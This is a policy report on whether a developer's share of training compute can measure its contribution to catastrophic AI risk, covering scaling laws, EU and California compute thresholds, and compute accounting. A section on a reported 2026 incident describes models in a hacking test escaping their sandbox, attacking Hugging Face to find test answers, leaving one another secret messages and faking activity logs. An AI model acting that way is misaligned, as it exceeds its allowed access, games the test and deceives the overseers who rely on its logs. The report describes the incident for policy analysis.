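# Training compute share as a measure of an AI developer's contribution to catastrophic risk

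## What a share of training compute is meant to show

A developer's training compute share is the fraction of the computing work behind advanced AI models that it did. An analyst counts the arithmetic operations that each developer in a stated group used for training over a stated period, then divides one developer's count by the group's total. Regulators already use amounts of training compute to decide which AI models need attention. A share seems like a natural way to estimate how much a single company contributes to catastrophic risk, meaning the probability of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or permanent loss of human control.

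In its simplest form, the claim is that if a developer used 30% of the compute that went into training frontier models (the most capable of their time) last year, it accounts for 30% of the risk. The share of compute can be measured, though with difficulty, but the share of risk has to be inferred from it. That inference assumes that compute produces capability, that capability produces risk, and that the developer's share remains 30% throughout.

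### Training runs, FLOP and the share

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. A single arithmetic step on numbers in floating-point form (a computer's version of scientific notation) is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's rating in FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

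An Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore occupy 50,000 of these chips for more than ten weeks at their full rated speed, which real runs do not reach. Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data with the formula C = 6 × N × D, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this formula for all 809 models in its dataset.

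Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training is the rest of training, including fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Once the model is in use, every answer takes further operations, known as inference compute. Developers also use compute on experiments and failed runs, which never reach users.

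Once the analyst has settled which of these to count, the share itself is simple. Write Cᵢ for the compute of developer i. Then

sᵢ = Cᵢ / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

where the sum runs over all n developers in the group, developer i included. If the group spent 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and one member spent 3 × 10²⁶ of it, that member's share is 0.3. Shares always add up to 1, so they carry no information about the size of the whole. If every developer trains ten times as much next year, all the shares stay where they are, whatever happens to the danger.

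### Why compute should track capability

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, link training compute to risk through three correlations: compute with pretraining loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so lower is better.

The link from compute to loss has the best support. Researchers who train series of models of increasing size find that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, and they call such regularities scaling laws; Heim and Koessler point to work by Kaplan and colleagues from 2020 and by Hoffmann and colleagues from 2022, among others. The usual form is a power law:

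L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below L₀, because text is partly unpredictable, and a and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their data. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above L₀. With an illustrative α of 0.05, that fraction is about 11%, and halving the loss above L₀ takes roughly a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The law is therefore good evidence that more compute gives a better predictor of text, but it is no evidence that doubling the compute gives something twice as good.

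It also holds only for a given way of training. Better methods or data move the whole curve, and there are signs that it has moved a lot recently. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). (Perplexity is another way to express loss.) According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. For the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extra compute, better methods or both could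 have caused the acceleration, and the loss figures alone don't show which.

Loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. Heim and Koessler note that performance on some tasks has got worse as models improved overall, in a few cases recovering with still larger models, and that abilities sometimes appear in jumps. Some of these jumps may be artefacts of measurement, because a test that accepts only the exact right answer does not show partial progress. A more recent difficulty is that, as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on the RL stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL.

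Mertens and colleagues skipped loss and compared compute directly with test scores. They used the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated how much of the variation each factor explains. Compute accounts for 80–90% of performance for the best models and 32% across all models. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%.

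This is the strongest evidence that compute produces capability, but the 80–90% figure can make a compute share seem more reliable than it is. The figure describes how the best models of an early and a late period reached their capabilities, and training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them. Most other factors look small next to growth that large. A compute share compares rivals at one moment, when their budgets may differ by a factor of three or ten, so the other differences between them matter more. The data also stop just before o3 and its successors.

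### Why capability should track risk, and how closely

The argument that more capable models pose more risk rests mostly on reasoning, with little measurement. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and it could do more damage if it pursued aims its developers did not intend. More people will also rely on it for more important things, so its failures will matter more. Heim and Koessler make all three points, but they add that greater accuracy and robustness reduce some kinds of failure, and they think it is impossible at present to say which effect is larger. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how many malicious actors there are and what they can do, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

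Correlation weakens quickly across a chain of imperfectly correlated quantities. In the simplest case, where each quantity depends linearly on the one before it plus some noise, the correlations multiply. Three links with a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 each would leave a correlation of about 0.51 between the first quantity and the last.

Yet noise is the lesser problem for the 30% claim. Suppose that compute predicted risk perfectly. The shares would still match only if risk were proportional to compute, Rᵢ = k × Cᵢ, with the same k for every developer. Take two developers with 30% and 70% of the compute. If risk grows with the square of compute, the smaller one accounts for about 16% of the risk. If risk grows with the square root, it accounts for about 40%. In both cases the developer with more compute is the riskier one, every time, and in both cases the figure of 30% is wrong. (All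 this assumes that one can add up developers' risks in the first place, which is doubtful when several of them act at once.)

### Filter, ranking, division

How much this matters depends on what compute is used for. A regulator can use it to pick out the models worth examining, and an analyst can use it to rank developers. It can also be used to assign each developer a share of the risk or of the cost.

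Heim and Koessler favor training compute as a filter partly because it is a single number that is easy to calculate. Developers plan expensive training runs in advance, so they can estimate compute before training starts and have precautions in place during the run. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. It is hard to game, because cutting compute and changing nothing else produces a weaker model. The computing bill also rises with compute (they estimate about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶), so the filter excludes small firms and universities. A benchmark score or an expert's estimate of risk may reflect the danger more directly, but neither can be obtained as early or as easily.

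Training compute is quantifiable, but Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that the usefulness of compute thresholds depends on clear accounting standards. The lack of a standard method is tolerable when compute is used only as a filter. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate a modest counting error seldom changes which side of a threshold a frontier model falls on. But the same error directly changes a developer's percentage share of training compute.

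They argue that compute should serve only as an "initial filter", and that tests of what the model can do should decide which safeguards its developer must adopt. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes the same two-stage system, in which every model above a certain amount of compute is tested and only those the tests show to be dangerous are restricted. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also rates capability thresholds a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds. Existing laws mostly follow this pattern. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

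The first stage can be a crude filter because the second stage tests the models it catches. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and this is now a real concern. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, though a reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

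Using compute to rank developers requires a closer link between compute and risk than using it as a filter. Risk must rise with compute even among developers with similar totals, though not necessarily in proportion. Comparisons of this kind are already common. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, compares Anthropic's growth in compute spending with OpenAI's threefold growth. It counts spending on every use of compute, so it ranks the companies more by size of operation than by training. Pachocki also wants a measure for comparing developers, and proposes loss.

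Dividing blame for a catastrophe by share of training compute requires each developer's contribution to the risk to be fully proportional to its compute, and no later test corrects mistakes. Heim and Koessler say that the cruder a proxy is, the less costly and less definitive the requirements based on it should be, and a percentage of the blame is a highly definitive consequence.

### Proposals that split a bill by compute

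Few people have proposed using compute to divide responsibility for a catastrophe among AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues make a related suggestion, that courts might treat compute as one indicator of how foreseeable a harm was. The closest proposal is Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If one frontier company caused a disaster and could not pay for it, the other frontier companies would together cover the unpaid cost, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would approximate riskiness from inputs such as compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits uses a formula to set its charges. The article assigns no weights to these inputs, and a shorter version, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), omits parameter count.

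Friedman wants safer firms to owe less, so that firms have a reason to take care. A formula based only on compute and revenue would not give them that reason, because two firms that matched on both would owe the same amount even if only one had spent heavily on safeguards. A firm could reduce what it owed only by training less or selling less.

Proposed insurance schemes for AI catastrophes mostly don't base their prices on compute. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government indemnify developers in exchange for fees based on expert surveys, scored to reward honest answers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a mutual through which frontier developers would insure each other, modeled on the one that serves American nuclear plants. The closest thing to a compute rule is a footnote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), under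 which the coverage that smaller developers must buy could scale with their "activity levels".

Taxes on compute have more advocates, though usually for reasons other than danger. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a tax on the FLOP each company uses as a way to penalise inefficiency. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues against taxing compute to slow AI's disruption of work, and quotes a comparison with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, favours a tax on training runs because of the danger, with the tax rising faster than in proportion to a run's size. A developer that used 30% of all compute on one giant run would then pay well over 30% of the tax if its rivals had spread theirs over small runs. A reader's comment on *Data taxation: a proposal for slowing down AGI progress* argues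 that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds a great deal of risk, and a company that later trains a similar model adds less. By that argument, two companies could use the same compute and add different amounts of risk.

Treating a developer's share of training compute as its share of risk extends an idea whose main defenders developed it for screening models. Compute share is a sounder basis for dividing the cost of oversight. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish taxes meant to correct a harm from taxes meant to pay for oversight. A corrective tax has to track the harm closely, because a poor proxy will overcharge some firms and undercharge others. A tax that funds inspectors can be based on whatever creates the need for inspection, and frontier training compute is one of their examples. A developer with 30% of the compute might fairly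 pay 30% of the inspection bill, even if its share of the risk were 10% or 60%.

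## How existing laws count and use training compute

Several laws set a fixed amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, and attach duties to the models or companies above it. As of December 2026, the two main thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. None of these laws uses training compute to apportion anything among developers.

### The lines in force

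The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies any model with such capabilities as a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The duties remain if the Commission disagrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users. It can change the threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that leaves the rest of the Act unchanged. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning,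 2025) points out that the threshold could be raised or lowered. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that it was still 10²⁵ in September 2026.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a framework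 for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on the risks of using its own models internally.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

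The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by experts whom Newsom had convened, helped shape SB 53's compute threshold. It described training compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost and expressed scepticism about thresholds based only on company size. It also advised lawmakers to combine compute with other measures and to plan for updates. The law partly follows this advice. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

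New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for both. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test with one based on revenue. Of the tests these states considered, the abandoned one came closest to measuring a developer's whole training effort, which a compute share requires.

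No federal statute sets a training compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden rule on chip exports that used the 10²⁶ figure. Members of Congress have proposed new laws on frontier AI, but none has passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal law.

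### What goes into the count

Analysts who agree on a compute threshold can still disagree about whether a model exceeds it if they count compute differently. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It includes both integer and floating-point operations, so changing the number format doesn't reduce the total. Experiments and failed runs appear not to count, because the definition concerns the compute used to train a particular model.

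The definition does not mention synthetic data, meaning training data that another model has generated. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP generating such data and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP training on it. SB 53 applies if both count, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if only the training counts. The preamble to the EU AI Act does list synthetic data generation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, among the activities that count. None of these regimes counts the compute that a model uses after training, as Ansari notes.

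The two systems also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 53 has no such fraction. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a giant open model is probably not covered.

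Counting every stage makes the law harder to evade. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe ways to build a very capable model while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a trained model. If the original run counts towards the new model's total, some of these methods stop working.

However, the same rule means that figures developers report under these laws cannot simply be added up to calculate a compute share, because it counts the base model's training compute again for each version built from it. If a developer trains a base model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then makes three improved versions, each with another 10²⁵, each version has a legal total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The legal totals of all four models add up to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer used only 1.3 × 10²⁶. A rival that trained four separate models from scratch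 would have no such inflation.

The estimates are also not very precise. The Commission's guidelines accept a margin of error of 30%. Such errors matter less for a threshold than for a share. If two developers had used the same amount of compute, but one estimate was 30% too low and the other 30% too high, their calculated shares would be 35% and 65%.

### Covered or not covered

Each of these thresholds divides models or companies into two groups. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP are both frontier models in California, and their developers must file the same reports if they are in the same revenue tier. Similarly, a company with $501 million in revenue and one with $50 billion both count as large under the revenue test.

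The thresholds also apply to single models, so they can rank developers differently than compute share does. If one developer trains a single model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a rival trains five separate models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, the rival has used 80% of their combined training compute, but SB 53 covers only the first developer. Under the EU's threshold, all six models count as systemic risks.

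SB 53 mentions proportion once, in its opening findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. But the law contains no formula for that scale, and it leaves large developers to assess the risks of their own models. None of these laws offers a precedent for treating a developer's share of compute as its share of risk.

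### How many models a fixed line catches

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast how many, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. They first projected the world's total AI compute, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They spread this training compute over models of different sizes, following the 2017–2023 pattern, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

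| Median forecast (90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

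The first two rows are running totals, and the last is an annual count. The medians imply roughly 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover about 15 new models every year.

The forecast's intervals are wide, and they still leave out some sources of error. The database omits obscure models, which pushes the counts down, although this matters less near the frontier. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep putting most of their compute into the largest models, which could push the counts up. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast for that threshold may be too high. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within their 90% intervals, but they had fitted the model to the same period. The forecast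 counts models anywhere in the world, including some that no European or American regulator would cover.

A relative threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a developer planning a training run would need to know the size of the largest run so far, which a competitor may be keeping secret. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A fixed threshold does better on all three criteria. A relative threshold, like a compute share, also does not reflect growth common to all developers. Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

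Their data are also useful for calculating shares. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 90% of the training compute in the database, so an analyst could leave out the smaller ones and lose only about a tenth of the total. But a single model can also make up a large part of a year's total. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute for models released in 2020, while the largest model of 2022 accounted for 15%. A developer's share for a given year can therefore change a lot depending on whether its largest model came out in December or January.

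### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

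One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and another was an unreleased prototype. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told two Assembly committees on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, named several possibilities, including the compute threshold, a financial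 threshold, the 50 deaths or injuries and the $1 billion in damage.

The money test can be ruled out straight away. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes the duty in the same way. The harm tests explain most of the rest. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

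- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury

The break-in apparently injured no one, and there is no evidence on record that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. It therefore fell outside all three categories, regardless of how much compute was used to train the models.

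The fourth kind requires no injury or damage. It covers a frontier model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That wording is narrower than KQED's reading, which is that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, whereas the "behavior" in the law is deceiving the developer. There was also evidence of such deception. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this made the incident reportable, if at least one of the models involved was above the compute threshold.

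OpenAI has published no compute figure that would settle whether either model was above the threshold. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. That is doubtful for compute, since Kumar and Manning cite estimates from April 2025, five months before the law passed, that put two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if true, it would be weak evidence about the models of July 2026. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That explanation concerns the type of incident, not compute.

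The harm tests were enough to keep the break-in itself out of SB 53. The compute threshold could have mattered only for the deception, and California has not said publicly whether it did. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and followed it with a subpoena.

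OpenAI's proposal for amending SB 53 would leave the law's compute threshold unchanged. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or under evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in even if nobody died. One executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thinks the extra cost might also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors.

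### The proposal to lower the line to 10²⁵

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a wealthy laboratory that had nothing to sell yet.

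Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the lower threshold would cover about 77 models by the end of 2026, compared with 24 above 10²⁶ FLOP. The financial tests would then exclude smaller developers' models, so the lower threshold would mostly add models from the biggest companies. California's threshold looks weakest in its coverage of these models. SB 53 requires a report with each new *frontier* model, so a large developer can release a very capable model below 10²⁶ FLOP without a report.

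At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru gave a practical reason for reconsidering the compute line. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems. One of the models involved was not a frontier model. Guru also told the committees that some attackers split an operation into small steps, give the simple ones to less capable open models, and return to a frontier model to finish. Neither a compute line nor a compute share handles such operations well, because the damage comes from using the models together and the smaller model may fall below any line a legislature would consider.

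California's lawmakers knew that their threshold might miss dangerous models. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Newsom made a stronger version of this point in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, arguing that focusing on only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security".

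Lawmakers could instead drop compute and regulate models according to what they can do. Anthropic proposes keeping a compute threshold for now, but notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Ansari, who is more critical of compute thresholds, also thinks they are necessary as a first screen, although they cannot govern what happens once a model is in use.

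The Hugging Face case supports keeping a compute threshold, largely regardless of how well compute predicts danger, because the harm happened during a capability test. A law that applied only to models that had already failed such a test would have come too late to require a secure sandbox, since nobody knew the result until the models were out of the sandbox. A law with a compute threshold applies before training begins, so it can require precautions for the test itself. A low threshold is safer than a high one for this purpose, because at worst it makes the developer of a harmless model build a stronger sandbox than necessary.

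## Choosing which compute to count and what to divide it by

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 28% of the AI chips in use at the five largest frontier developers, 11–15% of all AI chips in operation, and about 9% of all AI chips sold by then. It owned very few of them. These shares are consistent with one another and follow from estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A regulator applying a compute threshold can look up which compute the law counts, but no law defines a compute share, so whoever calculates one has to decide which compute to count, whose compute to divide it by, and over what period.

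### What to count

A developer's largest training run is a natural starting point because legal thresholds apply to single models, but it can be a tiny part of the developer's total compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At a fifth of the H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

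An analyst can instead add up the training compute of every model a developer released during the period. This method is fair to a company that trains many mid-sized models, as long as the analyst counts a shared base model only once. It leaves out models that the developer never released, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The total also depends on which compute the analyst includes for each model. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the rest made little difference then. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, later stages of training, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

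R&D compute covers all of this, along with experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. The widest count also includes inference, the compute used to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Anthropic had 68% as much total compute as OpenAI. If it put 60% of that into R&D (an illustrative figure), it had 82% as much R&D compute as OpenAI. The two would have had equal R&D compute if Anthropic's share was about 73%.

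Counting all compute also requires deciding whose compute it is when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows the companies' accounts. It counts the chips that run Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that ran OpenAI's models on Microsoft's service, because OpenAI did not pay for them. Those chips may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own supply. Adding that many would raise OpenAI's share among the five developers from 28% to 33%, although OpenAI could not have switched them to research.

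### How much of R&D goes into final runs

The choice between counting final runs and counting all R&D compute would hardly matter if every developer spent the same fraction of its R&D compute on final runs, because that fraction would cancel out of every share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. For OpenAI, it uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

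The Chinese companies' documents don't say how much of the money went on final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the models' training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800 chips (rated at 989 trillion operations per second) takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilization for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3.00, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from around those ranges. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research months before releasing it.

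| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Implied spending on final runs | $480 million | $27 million | $32 million |

Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on R&D compute, but MiniMax spent more on final training runs. If they were the only two developers, MiniMax's share would be 39% by R&D compute spending and 55% by spending on final training runs.

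The difference between MiniMax and Z.ai depends largely on one product. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's ratio falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, and Z.ai is ahead on both measures. An analyst interested in catastrophic risk could reasonably leave out a video generator, but should also leave out the research behind it, which the company's accounts don't list separately.

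These ratios are rough for other reasons too. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from others, not hardware it owned, so its true ratio may be lower. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, which makes estimates less certain for any model with a long RL stage. All three ratios are also shares of spending, not of operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If final runs took 10% of the spending but got twice as many operations per dollar as the rest, they would account for 18% of the FLOP.

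Even so, final runs are clearly a minority of R&D spending at all three companies. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders, so more of its budget can go to final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, because Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the explanation is right, counting only final runs understates the leaders' contribution, since it leaves out experiments that also helped their followers.

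### The case for counting R&D compute

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. A developer's R&D compute may therefore still be a good guide to how fast its models are improving, even though the size of its latest training run has become a poor guide to what that model can do.

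Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

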